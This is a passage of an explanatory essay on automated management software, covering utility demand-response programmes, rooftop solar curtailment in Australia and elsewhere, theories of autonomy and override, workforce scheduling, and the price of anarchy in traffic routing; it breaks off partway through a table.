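# Stability, efficiency and individual choice in automated management

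## What an automated manager does, and what autonomy means

An automated manager is software that allocates a shared resource, or directs how people use it, with little or no human decision in each case. Utilities use it to hold down electricity demand at busy hours, transplant networks to rank patients for donated organs, and employers to draw up shifts. Many of these systems work by optimisation, in which a designer specifies a quantity to maximise or minimise and the software searches for the allocation that does so. Individuals' wishes and the knowledge of people on the spot affect the allocation only so far as the designer has included them in the formula or left room for them outside it. The dispute about automated management is over how much room to leave, and when the good of the whole system justifies overriding a person's choice.

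### A three-hour heating event

Seattle City Light, the city's public utility, ran a pilot called TempWise in which it adjusted the smart thermostats of customers who had signed up. The *TempWise Pilot Program FAQ* gives an example in which it is 23 degrees Fahrenheit (−5 °C) outdoors and the household has set its thermostat to 71. The utility's software lowers the setting to 69 at 5 pm, and it returns to 71 at 8 pm. The pilot aimed for 3,000 customers and a 2-megawatt reduction in demand, or about 670 watts per customer, which is less than half of what a portable electric heater draws.

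The utility committed to changing the thermostat by at most 3 degrees, for at most three hours, in at most fifteen events a season, and never on weekends or holidays. Each of these limits is a constraint, which the system may not violate even when doing so would better serve its objective. A constraint protects only what it specifies; the 3-degree limit is relative to the household's own setting and sets no minimum temperature, so a family that already keeps its rooms at 62 to save money could find the thermostat at 59.

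Constraints rule commands out, but they do not pick one from those that remain. For that the software needs an objective function, the formula whose value it tries to make as large or as small as possible. Kaiser, Valverde and Hug (2026), in *Residential Peak Load Reduction via Direct Load Control under Limited Information*, set theirs out in full. With the utility of the canton of Zurich they ran a controller for 22 single-family homes on one transformer. It could block heat pumps and electric water heaters, though not start them, and it could start and stop the charging of some electric cars. In simplified notation, it made this sum as small as possible:

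Σ (Pₜ − R)²

Pₜ is the total power at the transformer in quarter-hour t, R is a reference level (the average load on a similar past day), and the sum runs over the 96 quarter-hours of the coming day. Because the deviations are squared, the penalty grows faster than the deviation itself. If one quarter-hour is 10 kilowatts above the reference and another is exactly on it, their squared deviations add up to 100. If both are 5 kilowatts above, the total is 50. So the software shifts heating from the higher quarter-hour to the lower one, although the households use the same energy either way.

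Comfort is protected by constraints rather than by a term in that sum. They limit how long the controller may block a heat pump in a day and at a stretch, and set the pause between two blocks. A car's owner gives a departure time and a level of charge, and the plan has to meet them. The constraints seem to have worked, since no participant in the final survey reported an unwanted change in temperature. But the sum also has no term for how the waiting is shared among households. If blocking one household up to its limit every day and its neighbour never gave the lowest total, the software would choose that plan.

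A designer who wants the software to consider how much discomfort it causes, as well as keep within a fixed limit, needs to give discomfort a weight, which sets how much it counts against other goals. Suppose that a two-degree cut in heating over three hours (six degree-hours) saves 2 kilowatt-hours, which would have cost the utility 60 cents each, or $1.20 in total. If the objective function prices discomfort at 10 cents a degree-hour, the discomfort counts as 60 cents and the software makes the cut. At 30 cents a degree-hour, it counts as $1.80 and the software leaves the heating alone. Somebody has to choose the price, because no instrument on the grid can measure it. Any two goals in one formula need the same kind of choice. Mande, Green and colleagues tested a water-heater controller that puts hot water first and then optimises electricity cost and greenhouse-gas emissions together.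 To combine those two goals, someone has to decide how many dollars avoiding a kilogram of carbon dioxide is worth.

The last part is the feedback loop, in which the manager measures, compares, acts, and measures again. A household thermostat is the simplest example. The Zurich controller added a second loop on top of it. Every 15 minutes it computed a plan for the next 24 hours, sent out only the first quarter-hour's commands, and started over. It had no readings of room or water temperature, and household meter data arrived only once a day, so for the houses it relied mostly on forecasts and a record of its own past commands. These gaps mattered because the formula treated a water heater as drawing power for as long as the controller left it free to run. On summer days most of the heaters finished heating soon after their release, before the midday surplus of solar power that they should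 have absorbed. In winter the daily peaks were 2 to 5 kilowatts lower than under the utility's older scheme, which switches off whole groups of devices at once, but no lower than with no control at all. Kaiser and colleagues caution that technical faults and an uncertain baseline may have affected these figures. Still, a good score on the formula does not guarantee a lower peak at the transformer, and a feedback loop can correct only the errors that its measurements detect.

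### Stability and efficiency

Seattle City Light says it holds events because demand is high at those hours "and power costs more", and because the combined savings can lead to "a more stable grid system". Its *TempWise Pilot* page, written after the pilot ended, adds times "when the grid is constrained". Lower costs and grid stability are different goods, and the case for overriding someone's choice depends a great deal on which is at stake.

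System stability is a system's ability to stay within safe operating limits after a disturbance. Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025) note in *Take the Load Off*, a Canadian trial of automated heating and hot-water control, that supply and demand on a power grid must balance at every instant. If the gap grows too large, protective equipment starts to disconnect power stations and districts, and the failure can spread. A blackout affects the household that turned its heating down as well as the one that refused, and neither can restore the power by paying the other.

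Efficiency means getting the most total value, or the least total cost, from a resource. Google, which makes the Nest thermostats that many of these programmes use, explains peak events by saying that running extra power plants for a few hours on a few days a year is expensive and raises everybody's costs. If too few people take part, the utility buys the expensive power and bills rise a little. Some people would reasonably prefer a higher bill to a colder room. Households can also accept the discomfort in return for payment, as they did in Seattle for a $20 gift card a season. Efficiency in this sense depends only on the total, so an efficient change may leave some people worse off. Economists also use the word in a weaker sense, after Vilfredo Pareto, for any arrangement in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

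The same thermostat command can serve efficiency or stability. For customers of one electricity retailer, Google distinguishes ordinary "rush hours", which fall between 6 am and 10 pm, from "critical" ones, which respond to an urgent need on the grid and may come at any time of day. Both lower the thermostat setting. When a command is defended as good for the system, it helps to ask what would happen if people refused it. The claim is about efficiency if bills would rise, and about stability if the operator would have to start cutting off neighbourhoods. A stability claim also has to be true of the particular evening. If there are fifteen events in a winter and the grid is in real danger during two of them, stability doesn't justify the other thirteen.

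Stability fits most naturally among the constraints (the load on this transformer must never exceed its rating) and efficiency in the objective function. The Zurich formula does not clearly separate the two. Kaiser and colleagues did not monitor voltages or currents, and their sum penalises a load 5 kilowatts above the reference equally whether the transformer is near its limit or half idle. That is reasonable with little data, and it lets companies use the scheme without a model of the grid. But nobody can tell from a command whether it prevented an overload or only smoothed the load curve.

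### What a person can lose

If an automated manager lowers the thermostat from 71 to 69 and the household would rather it had not, the household has arguably lost some autonomy. The word has several meanings, and philosophers often distinguish it from freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* ties freedom to the ability to act, and autonomy to whether the desires behind the act are a person's own. A broader sense is more useful for judging an automated manager. In this sense, autonomy is a person's standing to decide matters that are theirs, with real options and without being subject to another's unchecked power.

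The most obvious loss is the outcome, a room at 71 degrees. Many economists and utilitarian philosophers hold that people are better off the more their preferences are satisfied. On this view, the loss is small and measurable in principle, and a gift card may well make up for it. A family that was out for the evening has lost nothing, and a system that perfectly predicted everyone's preferences and acted on them would cause no loss.

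The legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked for more than this. On his account, autonomy requires appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence (Davradou and Wood, 2000, *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*). Raz imagined a man who has fallen into a pit. Nobody pushed or tricked him, but he has only trivial options left and cannot lead his life on his own terms. The man is also miserable, so it is hard to say how much of the trouble is the missing options. *Autonomy and Options* therefore uses a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen to give a cleaner case, in which a person gets whatever they would have chosen, and gets it because they would have chosen it, but has no control over whether they get it. That is a fair description of life under the perfect predictive system. The missing control is plainly a different loss from a cold room,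 though whether it is a serious one is a further argument. *Autonomy and Options* also treats autonomy as a pattern that runs through a life or a long stretch of it, so a change of two degrees for three hours hardly affects it, but software that fixes someone's working hours every week might.

Philip Pettit, the main contemporary theorist of republican freedom, instead locates the harm in one person's arbitrary power over another, whether or not it is used. He defines people as free to the extent that nobody else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*). The standard illustration is a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. The slave is still not free, because the master could start whipping him tomorrow.

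Pettit (2009), in *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom*, reaches the same conclusion in steps. For Thomas Hobbes, a man is free if the door he pushes on happens to be open. Isaiah Berlin replied that every door must be open, since otherwise a prisoner could free himself by ceasing to want to leave. Pettit adds that if open doors were enough, you could make yourself free by flattering a doorkeeper into opening them all, which is absurd. Interference must therefore be unlikely whichever option you choose, and stay unlikely even if the other party turns hostile. Seattle City Light promised never to override a customer's decision to opt out of an event. Under Pettit's test, that promise secures the customer's freedom only if a contract, a regulator or the customer's own power to leave would stop the utility from withdrawing it at will.

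Some control passes this test. In another of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, even if she pleads for them sooner. Bob has power over her, but he answers to her for how he uses it, so it is not arbitrary. Customers in Seattle had signed up for the pilot and could leave it by email, which puts the utility in something like Bob's position.

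A person can suffer one of these losses without the others. Critics of the republican view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, describe a community that regulates life down to the tiniest detail, always by known and non-arbitrary rules. Its members are protected from arbitrary power but have almost no choice. Conversely, an employer's scheduling software may so far have granted a worker every shift she asked for, while the employer remains free to change the rules without explanation. She has the outcomes she wanted and options to choose from, but no protection. Compensation is therefore an incomplete answer to complaints about autonomy, because it makes up for the cold evening but doesn't give people more choice or protect them from arbitrary power.

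### Three acts that people call an override

Utilities and researchers use "override" and "opt out" inconsistently, which is harmless until someone has to write a rule. Seattle City Light uses "override" for a customer cancelling the hour of pre-heating or pre-cooling before some events, but also promises not to "override" a customer's decision to opt out. Bailey and colleagues describe households that stop an automatic cut with a button on an app, and call this overriding in one place and opting out in another. The *Terms and Conditions* of a thermostat programme at another utility, Electrical District No. 3, use both terms for the same turn of the dial.

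In a central override, the system sets aside a choice that a person has made or would make. The Seattle event is a mild example, since the household chose 71 and the software changed it to 69 with the household's prior agreement.

An opt-out, by contrast, lets a person cancel an action that the system would otherwise take for them. It concerns their own affairs and they don't have to give a reason, though they may lose something by opting out. Electrical District No. 3 warns that customers who opt out regularly may forfeit their incentives and their eligibility, and Portland General Electric pays its reward only to those who take part in at least half of the event hours. The choice is still real if opting out means losing a gift card, but it would be mostly nominal if it meant losing a job or electricity supply.

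In a local override, a worker or professional departs from what the system recommends, usually on someone else's behalf and often because of something the system has no data on. For example, a caretaker might keep the heating on in a block of flats during an event because a tenant has just come home from hospital. He should be able to give his reason, and other people may be harmed if he is wrong. A householder should be able to override the system at any time, for any reason, and it would be intrusive to demand an explanation from someone who is simply cold. A grid dispatcher should have to explain an override and submit to review. Some departures from a central command fit neither case, because software makes them to enforce constraints and no one on the spot makes a judgment. In the Zurich homes, a local module changed 7.2% of the heat-pump commands and 16.5% of the water-heater commands,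 mostly because of communication faults and mismatched settings.

Someone who designs or reviews an automated manager has to decide several questions, roughly in this order. The first is what has to stay stable, and for whom. The next are how much better central control performs than the alternatives, how people's preferences enter the objective function, whether the loss of choice counts as a harm in itself, and who sets the objective and its weights. The last are whether prices, quotas or defaults could replace direct control, when people on site may overrule the software, and how the people it manages can consent, leave and appeal. Stability comes first because a system that protects nobody from a collapse can offer only savings in return for the choices it sets aside.

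## Deciding what must be kept stable, and for whom

### Constraints and penalties

A designer can build stability into an automated manager as a constraint or as a penalty. A constraint affects the software's decisions only when the quantity it restricts nears its limit. A penalty is a term in the objective function that grows as the quantity moves away from a target, and it affects every decision, even when nothing is near failing.

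Suppose engineers know that a system is safe as long as some deviation stays within 5 units. The designer sets a penalty of 10 times the deviation squared and measures people's discomfort in the same points. When the deviation is 2, the penalty is 10 × 2² = 40. Cutting the deviation to 1 would lower the penalty to 10 × 1² = 10, which saves 30 points. If the cut causes 20 points of discomfort, the software makes it, because the total improves by 10. But the system was already safe at 2, so a constraint set at 5 would have avoided that discomfort.

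The same formula can also do too little. Say that each unit of deviation removed costs people c points of discomfort, and that the weight on the penalty is w (10 in the example). The software goes on cutting until a further small cut would cost as much as it saves, which happens at a deviation of

d = c / 2w

With c at 20 and w at 10, the software stops correcting once the deviation falls to 1. On a bitterly cold night the same cut might hurt ten times as much, which raises c to 200 and the stopping point to 10. That is twice the safe limit, so the software would leave a deviation of 8 uncorrected. Doubling the weight w to 20 lowers the stopping point on the cold night to 5, but it also lowers the stopping point on the mild afternoon to 0.5. A weight high enough to protect the system on the worst night therefore makes the software more intrusive the rest of the time.

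Penalties are still useful. A constraint works only if the manager can measure the quantity and respond in time, and software with slow or patchy readings can't safely wait until the deviation reaches 4.9. If a constraint is impossible to satisfy, the software finds no plan at all, so engineers often let it break a limit and incur a very large penalty. A common compromise is a penalty that stays at zero up to a warning level, say 4, and climbs steeply from there. The Zurich formula had no such threshold, so the software could reduce its penalty by acting even on quiet days. Some deviations wear out equipment or waste fuel well inside the safe range. Penalizing them is reasonable, but that penalty is an efficiency cost, and the designer should be able to say roughly how much money it represents.

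### Why a grid can have too little demand

A power grid can fail if customers draw too little from it, so several Australian states can switch off household solar panels remotely. More than a third of the country's homes have panels. On a sunny Sunday in spring, when few people need heating or cooling and many factories are shut, the panels can supply nearly all the electricity a state uses.

AEMC's *Minimum system load governance and market arrangements* (2026), a consultation paper from the commission that makes the rules for Australia's national electricity market, explains the danger. The grid still relies on large spinning generators in coal, gas and hydro stations to control voltage and slow sudden changes in frequency. Each of these machines has a minimum output below which it cannot run stably. If a region needs three of them, each with a minimum of 100 megawatts, together they must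 produce at least 300. If customers use 1,500 megawatts and rooftop solar supplies 1,300, only 200 is left for the three machines to supply. Unless someone exports, stores or uses the extra 100, the operator has to shut down a machine it needs. The region also needs some slack, because a big industrial customer or an exporting power line can drop out without warning, and the sudden surplus could set off a chain of disconnections.

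The panels' electronics may also disconnect them from the grid when a fault on a transmission line disturbs the supply. Slides published by ESIG, an association of grid engineers, list this risk alongside the shortage of demand as a reason for South Australia's limit. The more the panels are producing, the more generation is lost at once if they disconnect, so reducing their output in advance reduces the possible loss. *Blunt Instrument*, a briefing from the energy-finance institute IEEFA, objects to treating rooftop solar as the problem and argues that cutting it off without compensation is only one of the possible solutions.

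The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the grid, uses three warning levels. They are spaced one "credible load contingency" apart, meaning a sudden loss of a large customer or export line that AEMO considers realistic. The last two columns give the thresholds for Christmas Day 2025.

| Level | State of demand | What AEMO does | South Australia | Victoria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two such losses away from level 3 | Monitors, and warns the market up to a week ahead | 34 MW | 1,695 MW |
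| 2 | One such loss away from level 3 | Recalls power lines from maintenance, shuts down non-essential generators, uses batteries | −116 MW | 1,195 MW |
| 3 | Too low for secure operation | Also orders network companies to raise demand, with rooftop solar cuts as the last resort | −468 MW | 695 MW |

South Australian demand fell to about −300 megawatts that day, which was past level 2 but had not reached level 3. Demand is negative when rooftops produce more power than the state consumes, and the surplus flows to neighbouring states. According to the AEMC, AEMO had directed a large battery at Blyth to stay connected and nearly empty from 7 am, so that it could absorb power if a customer or line disconnected. The battery's owner missed out on some trading, but no rooftop panels were switched off.

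AEMO recalculates the thresholds as conditions change. In March 2021 South Australia's limit was 400 megawatts. WattClarity's *Repair work on Heywood continues to affect South Australian region* reproduces the market notice, which applied that figure only "when SA is at risk of islanding", or losing its connection to the rest of the grid. On 31 August 2026 grid demand in the state fell to 2 megawatts, and pv magazine's *Rooftop solar meets 99.9% of South Australia electricity demand* (2026) describes batteries charging at above-average rates to take up the surplus. The two days are not strictly comparable because of the line outage in 2021, but that difference is a good reason to tie a limit to the conditions that make it necessary. Software with "keep demand above 400" coded as a permanent constraint would have cut off solar on days when the grid could manage without the cuts.

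### What the Australian backstop has done

The emergency backstop is the power to curtail rooftop solar remotely when other measures fall short. AEMO's *Managing Minimum System Load (MSL)* lists three episodes, all in South Australia.

The first was on 14 March 2021, during a planned outage that put the state at risk of separation. There was less cloud than forecast and less industrial demand, and demand on the grid dropped to 358 megawatts. According to AEMO's *Solar PV curtailment initiative by SA Government supports the NEM*, the operator told ElectraNet, which owns the transmission lines, to keep demand above 400 megawatts for about an hour from 3 pm. Renew Economy, an Australian energy news site, puts the resulting cut at 71 megawatts. About 17 came from large systems that the local network company controls directly, and about 14 from systems at homes and small businesses, whose owners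 had to appoint an agent able to switch the systems off.

How much this affected households depends on what is counted. Renew Economy's *Regulatory over-reach*, an opinion piece by critics of the scheme, reports that around 12,500 households had to buy electricity from the grid and received no compensation. *Maintaining operational demand in South Australia on 14 March 2021* (2021), the official incident report by the grid operator, AEMO, lists customer load impact as "Nil". Both can be right, because grid operators use "load impact" to mean interrupted supply. Nobody lost their supply, but households did lose the output of their own panels. If management software had an objective function that counted only interrupted supply, it would assign no penalty to these cuts, however long they lasted.

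The second episode was much larger. On the afternoon of 12 November 2022, a storm brought down a transmission tower, and most of South Australia ran as an electrical island for a week. The network company curtailed rooftop solar on six days (13 to 17 November and the 19th), for between four and nine hours a day and by up to about 410 megawatts. According to AEMO, this reduced the largest single loss the island might suffer to a level it could survive. This is about as strong as a stability claim gets, because the island could get no help from neighbouring grids.

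On 15 February 2024, after more transmission damage, AEMO ordered the state to hold demand above 301 megawatts, and the network company cut 51 megawatts of solar, 46 from large systems and 5 from small ones. AEMO says reducing solar was the only action then available.

In all three episodes, South Australia had lost its main connection to the neighbouring state or was at risk of losing it. Sunshine and low demand alone have not yet triggered the backstop on this record, which had no entry after February 2024 as of the start of September 2026. In August, *Like a fire drill for the grid* (Parkinson, 2026) reported on a plan to switch off rooftop systems as a test. Households lose their systems' output during a test even though there is no emergency, but a short test seems reasonable because an untested switch is a poor safeguard.

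New South Wales will phase in its own backstop by postcode from November 2026. It covers new and upgraded systems of up to 200 kilowatts, and network companies may use it only on AEMO's instruction. The NSW Government says the backstop will be used "only ... to keep the lights on if nothing else is working". Existing systems are exempt, although they contribute to the same surplus, so only owners of new and upgraded systems may have their output cut under the backstop in an emergency.

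The scheme restricts some households more than an emergency measure should. New systems need an internet connection to receive the command. Endeavour Energy's *NSW Emergency Backstop Mechanism*, the guidance from one of the state's network companies, requires the installer to limit exports to 1.5 kilowatts at any site without reliable internet until it gets a connection. That limit applies all year, even when the grid could use the power. It makes sense as an engineering precaution, since nobody can turn those systems down remotely, but it places a standing restriction on households with poor internet service to guard against an emergency that may never come.

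### Testing a claim of necessity

Sri Lanka's national grid collapsed shortly before noon on 17 October 2026. Within hours the National System Operator told rooftop solar owners to disconnect their systems until further notice. Power was back by the evening, and on 23 October the authorities repeated the instruction, again with no end date.

There is a decent case for the first afternoon's order. An operator restarting a dead grid has to match generation to demand as each district comes back, which is harder when large numbers of panels reconnect by themselves without the operator seeing them. The second order needs a different justification, which would have to be that the panels helped to cause the collapse or could cause another.

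The evidence on the cause was unsettled. According to the Indian Express's summary of the operator's preliminary report, the main coal plant's output fell from 187 megawatts to 5 in less than half a second, and the grid's frequency then fell from 49.9 hertz to 48.75 in two seconds. The operator found that no plant under its control had tripped at that stage, and suggested that a sudden loss of sources it does not control, such as rooftop solar, might explain the drop. It inferred this from the absence of such a trip, which leaves open whether the coal plant's drop in output was a cause or a symptom. The energy minister pointed to a suspected fault at a hydropower station, but the operator said the hydropower plants had stayed online.

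Rooftop solar had made an earlier blackout worse. In February 2025 a substation fault lowered the local voltage, and many inverters (the devices that connect panels to the grid) cut out. Some were set to disconnect when the voltage fell to just 94% of normal. Utilities then required settings that keep an inverter connected through a brief disturbance. Kumar M, who heads a grid-software company, told The Indian Express he estimated that less than half of rooftop capacity was using them. If his figure is about right, the problem is with particular inverters, and a narrower order could have covered only those, sparing owners who had complied. That order would have taken longer to carry out, because some old inverters cannot take the new settings and the operator may not know where they all are.

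The government also had a financial reason to want less solar. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, reports that the energy ministry suspended payments for surplus power from new rooftop systems from 11 September, five weeks before the blackout, citing the state utility's losses. The magazine rightly treats the utility's finances and the engineering case as separate matters, since a utility that is losing money may still be telling the truth about its grid. But a government with this motive might keep the panels off even if the engineering case proved weak, so someone without the motive should check it. Kumar thinks the grid's disturbance recorders, the inverter makers' logs and smart-meter data could settle the question.

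In a milder case from Sweden, the talk of stability is mostly about money. Varberg Energi ran a pilot last summer in which it remotely switched off solar panels 288 times across about 420 houses, avoiding forecast imbalances totalling 51 megawatt-hours. Dagens PS, a Swedish business news site, introduces this as a way to save the grid from imbalance. It later explains that an electricity supplier has to pay the national grid operator when its customers' production and consumption differ from its forecast, and that one bad quarter-hour can cost up to 100,000 kronor. The company said it gained by avoiding those charges.

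The amounts are small. Fifty-one megawatt-hours over 288 occasions is about 177 kilowatt-hours each time, or 0.4 kilowatt-hours per house if all of them took part. If the owners had refused, the grid operator would have corrected the imbalance with its reserves, and Varberg Energi would have paid for it. The claim is therefore about efficiency, though it bears indirectly on stability because such charges exist to make each supplier do its share of keeping the system in balance.

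The pilot seems fair on those terms. The software first calculated what a household would lose, and left the panels running if using its own electricity was worth more to the household. Customers also received a small fixed monthly payment so that they would not be worse off. In South Australia, the danger was more serious and, according to the scheme's critics, the households affected in 2021 got nothing. Real danger can justify making a cut compulsory, but it doesn't justify leaving the cost with the panels' owners.

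### Whose stability

Varberg Energi used its customers' panels to steady its own costs. Employers can use their workers' hours in a similar way, and scheduling software makes this easy.

Suppose a shop wants its wage bill to be 10% of sales every week, and wages are $20 an hour. The software forecasts sales of $40,000, $50,000 and $36,000 for the next three weeks, so it allots 200, 250 and 180 hours of work. The ratio that head office watches stays the same. But if three full-time employees have a fixed total of 120 hours a week and eight part-timers split the rest equally, each part-timer gets 10 hours in the first week, just over 16 in the second and 7.5 in the third. Sales rise by 25% and then fall by 28%, while the part-timers' hours and pay rise by 63% and then fall by 54%.

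The software has moved the variation from the company's accounts to the workers with the least secure hours, and made it larger. When sales vary, either hours or wages as a share of sales must vary too. The shop could let that share rise to 11% in a slow week and fall to 9% in a busy one. A large chain can absorb variation more easily than someone paying rent from 7.5 hours' wages. A requirement that the system be stable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which quantity should stay steady, and for whom.

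Employers might reply that erratic hours are unavoidable when customers' visits are erratic. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert, Kesavan and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomised experiment that tested this at 28 stores of the clothing chain Gap around San Francisco and Chicago. Of these, 19 adopted a package of new scheduling practices and 9 served as controls. Gap had already told all its stores to publish schedules two weeks ahead and to end on-call shifts, in which workers must keep the time free but learn only at the last minute whether to come in. The experiment therefore measured the added effect of further changes.

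Managers in the 19 stores made shift start and end times more uniform and tried to give people the same shifts from week to week. They offered a core group of part-timers a soft guarantee of at least 20 hours a week, and added staff at selected times. Employees could also use a phone app to swap shifts without going through a manager.

Over 35 weeks, median sales in these stores rose by 7% relative to the controls, and sales per hour of labour rose by 5%. A later analysis, *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert, Williams and Pendem, 2022), reports a smaller sales gain of 3.3%, a 1.8% reduction in hours of labour and a similar gain in productivity. The researchers also traced much of the instability to head office, which changed promotions late, gave stores inaccurate information about deliveries and sent executives on visits that managers had to staff for. No scheduling formula could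 have removed these causes, because it would have treated them as fixed.

Twenty-eight stores of one chain is a small sample, and the stores adopted the practices together, so the result can't be attributed to any one practice. Other retailers may have thinner margins or less predictable customers. Still, the result counts against the claim that shops cannot afford steady hours. Hours at Gap's stores had been less stable than the business required, and the wage ratio would not have shown this.

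### What to ask about a claimed limit

Reviewers of an automated manager will often read that "the load must not fall below this figure" or "labour must not exceed this share of sales". They should first find out who measured the limit. In Australia, AEMO measures the load limit and also issues the orders. In a submission to the rule-making commission, AEMO (2026) calls the level-3 threshold "a best estimate" from offline studies, in which engineers model the grid beforehand instead of calculating its limit live. Because the threshold is an estimate, the studies are worth checking.

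The three levels are not in the national electricity rules. A panel that advises on reliability wants to add them because it thinks leaving them out weakens transparency and accountability. AEMO objects that its methods are still changing and that rules would fix them too early. Following the existing arrangements for supply shortages might meet both concerns. The rules define a shortage condition by whether the probability of cutting customers off is "more than remote", and AEMO must publish guidelines that set out the technical detail. A similar scheme for the three levels would let AEMO change the numbers but require it to show how it got them.

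The next thing to examine is the margin, which the Australian levels set well because the gap between one level and the next corresponds to a physical event. On Christmas Day 2025, South Australia's level 2 was 352 megawatts above level 3, which was the size of the loss the margin guarded against. A round number with no event behind it deserves more suspicion. So does a margin that several people have added to without knowing about each other's additions. If the equipment fails at 6, and the manufacturer, the engineer and the programmer each take off 10% to be safe, the software will start to act at about 4.4. The level-3 estimate also has an error, so a reviewer should ask for both the estimate and the likely size of its error.

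The reviewer should then ask which less burdensome measures come first, and whether they are really in place. The Victorian Government lists exports to other states, cuts to wind and large solar farms, and orders to batteries to charge as steps before cuts to household solar. Some measures burden people even less. Since July 2026, retailers in several regions have had to offer households with smart meters three hours of free electricity in the middle of the day, which gives them a reason to run the washing machine while the sun is out. AEMO also pays some battery owners to keep room free for charging. By December 2025 it had signed two such contracts in Victoria but had failed to get any in South Australia.

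That failure bears on what "last resort" means. The options in an emergency depend on what people bought, built or contracted for in the years before. When AEMO said in 2024 that cutting solar was the only action available, that may well have been true at 12:16 that afternoon. But an operator that can cut household output without compensation has a weaker incentive to pay for batteries, so a reviewer should look at the earlier decisions as well as the emergency.

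Last, a limit should be temporary. The orders in South Australia lasted for hours, and the longest run of them ended when engineers put up temporary towers. The underlying need may also fade as batteries and other equipment take over some of the work of the spinning generators, letting the grid run safely with less demand. AEMC cites projections to 2031 in which South Australia has anywhere from zero to 135 days a year at level 3, but these leave out the behaviour of large batteries, whose numbers are growing quickly. AEMO warns against committing to expensive reforms before it updates the forecasts in late 2026.

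With a range that wide, nobody can say whether the backstop will be used rarely or regularly in spring. AEMO's contracts to buy this service from batteries can't run past 1 December 2029, although it has asked for an extension. A power to switch off people's panels could likewise lapse on a set date unless the operator measured the limit again and published the result.

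## Estimating what central control gains

When nothing is about to fail, an automated manager's decision to override people has to be justified by what it saves. Road traffic is a good example of how to estimate that saving, because economists have studied the theory for a century and researchers have tested it on data from real cities. A navigation service could shorten the average journey by assigning every driver a route, but the case for doing so depends on how much time it would save compared with letting drivers choose for themselves.

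Traffic is at equilibrium when no driver could reduce their travel time by switching routes while everyone else keeps theirs. The system optimum is the set of routes with the lowest total travel time. The price of anarchy is the total time at equilibrium divided by the total time at the optimum. According to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019), Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed this ratio in 1999, and Papadimitriou named it two years later. If the ratio is 1, central control cannot reduce total travel time. If it is 1.25, drivers choosing their own routes spend 25% more time in total than they would at the optimum, so perfect control would save 20% of the time they spend.

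### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described the simplest case in 1920, and *The price of anarchy is maximized at the percolation threshold* (2014) works through it. Two roads join the same two places. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road's time in hours equals the share of drivers who use it, so it takes 30 minutes with half the drivers and an hour with all of them. With free choice, everyone takes the narrow road, because it is never slower than the wide one, and everyone needs an hour. Total time is lowest when the drivers split evenly. Half of them then need an hour and half need 30 minutes, for an average of 45 minutes. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the two averages, 60/45, or 4/3.

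Nobody is worse off at the optimum than under free choice, but the optimum would not last if drivers could choose their road. With 100 drivers split evenly between the two roads, a driver who leaves the wide road cuts her journey from 60 minutes to 30.6 and adds 36 seconds to the journey of each of the 50 drivers already on the narrow one. Her gain of 29.4 minutes almost equals their combined loss of 30. The next driver has nearly as much reason to switch and does more harm. The last one to move gains nothing and adds a combined 59.4 minutes to the other 99 journeys.

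A toll on the narrow road can maintain the split. Suppose every driver would pay $10 to save half an hour. With a $10 toll, the narrow road takes 30 minutes and costs $10, which is no better than an hour on the wide one, so nobody has a reason to switch. But nobody is better off than before, because the drivers who save half an hour pay $10 for it. The toll raises an average of $5 per driver. If the road authority pays $5 back to every driver, everyone gains the equivalent of 15 minutes. Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007) show in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* that the same is true with the steeper delay formula that traffic engineers use. Tolls of this kind do not make drivers better off unless the money goes back to them.

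### Braess's shortcut

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that an extra road can slow everyone down. Suppose 4,000 drivers have to cross a town. The northern route begins with a narrow road and ends with a wide one, and the southern route begins with a wide road and ends with a narrow one. A wide road always takes 45 minutes. A narrow road takes one minute for every hundred drivers on it. The drivers split evenly between the routes, and each journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

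Now the town opens a shortcut that takes no time, from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, which is less than 45. Everyone therefore takes the northern narrow road, the shortcut and then the southern narrow road, and the journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Nobody goes back to an old route, because that would take 85 minutes.

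Closing the shortcut saves every driver 15 minutes. All 4,000 could vote for the closure out of self-interest, although each would use the shortcut if it were open. In Pigou's case, by contrast, the restriction makes the drivers on the wide road give up a quicker journey so that others can have one, and they get nothing in return unless someone pays them.

Software that controlled every driver's route could reduce total travel time slightly more than a barrier across the shortcut. The total is lowest when 500 drivers use the shortcut and take 45 minutes, while the other 3,500 use the old routes and take 67.5 minutes. The average is then about 64.7 minutes, 19 seconds less than with the shortcut closed. The barrier achieves 98% of the possible time saving without tracking anyone. Achieving the last 2% would make 3,500 people's journeys two and a half minutes longer than with the barrier.

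Youn and colleagues looked for roads like this by closing one street at a time in models of three cities. Most closures made traffic worse, but closing any one of six streets in Boston, seven in London or twelve in New York sped it up. Each count is for heavy traffic between one pair of places, and a street that slows those trips may be useful for others.

### The 4/3 bound and steeper delays

Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that drivers who choose their own routes never take more than 4/3 of the optimal total time if delays are linear, meaning that the time on each road is a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to its traffic. Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, shows that Pigou's roads reach this bound exactly, so no network of any size with linear delays can do worse. The proof of the 4/3 bound assumes that there are very many drivers, that none of them noticeably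 affects the traffic alone, that everyone takes the quickest route, and that the number of trips is fixed. Sakos also shows that the bound for linear delays rises to 5/2 if each user is big enough to change the delay.

The 4/3 bound fails on real roads, which slow down gradually at first and then sharply as they fill. Suppose the narrow road's time grows with the square of the share of drivers on it. Under free choice, everyone still takes it and still needs an hour. But taking the first few drivers off it now speeds up the rest by more than before. The table gives the optimum on Pigou's roads for increasingly steep delays.

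| Narrow road's time grows with | Drivers on the wide road (60 min) | Time on the narrow road | Average time | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The share of drivers | 50% | 30 min | 45 min | 1.33 |
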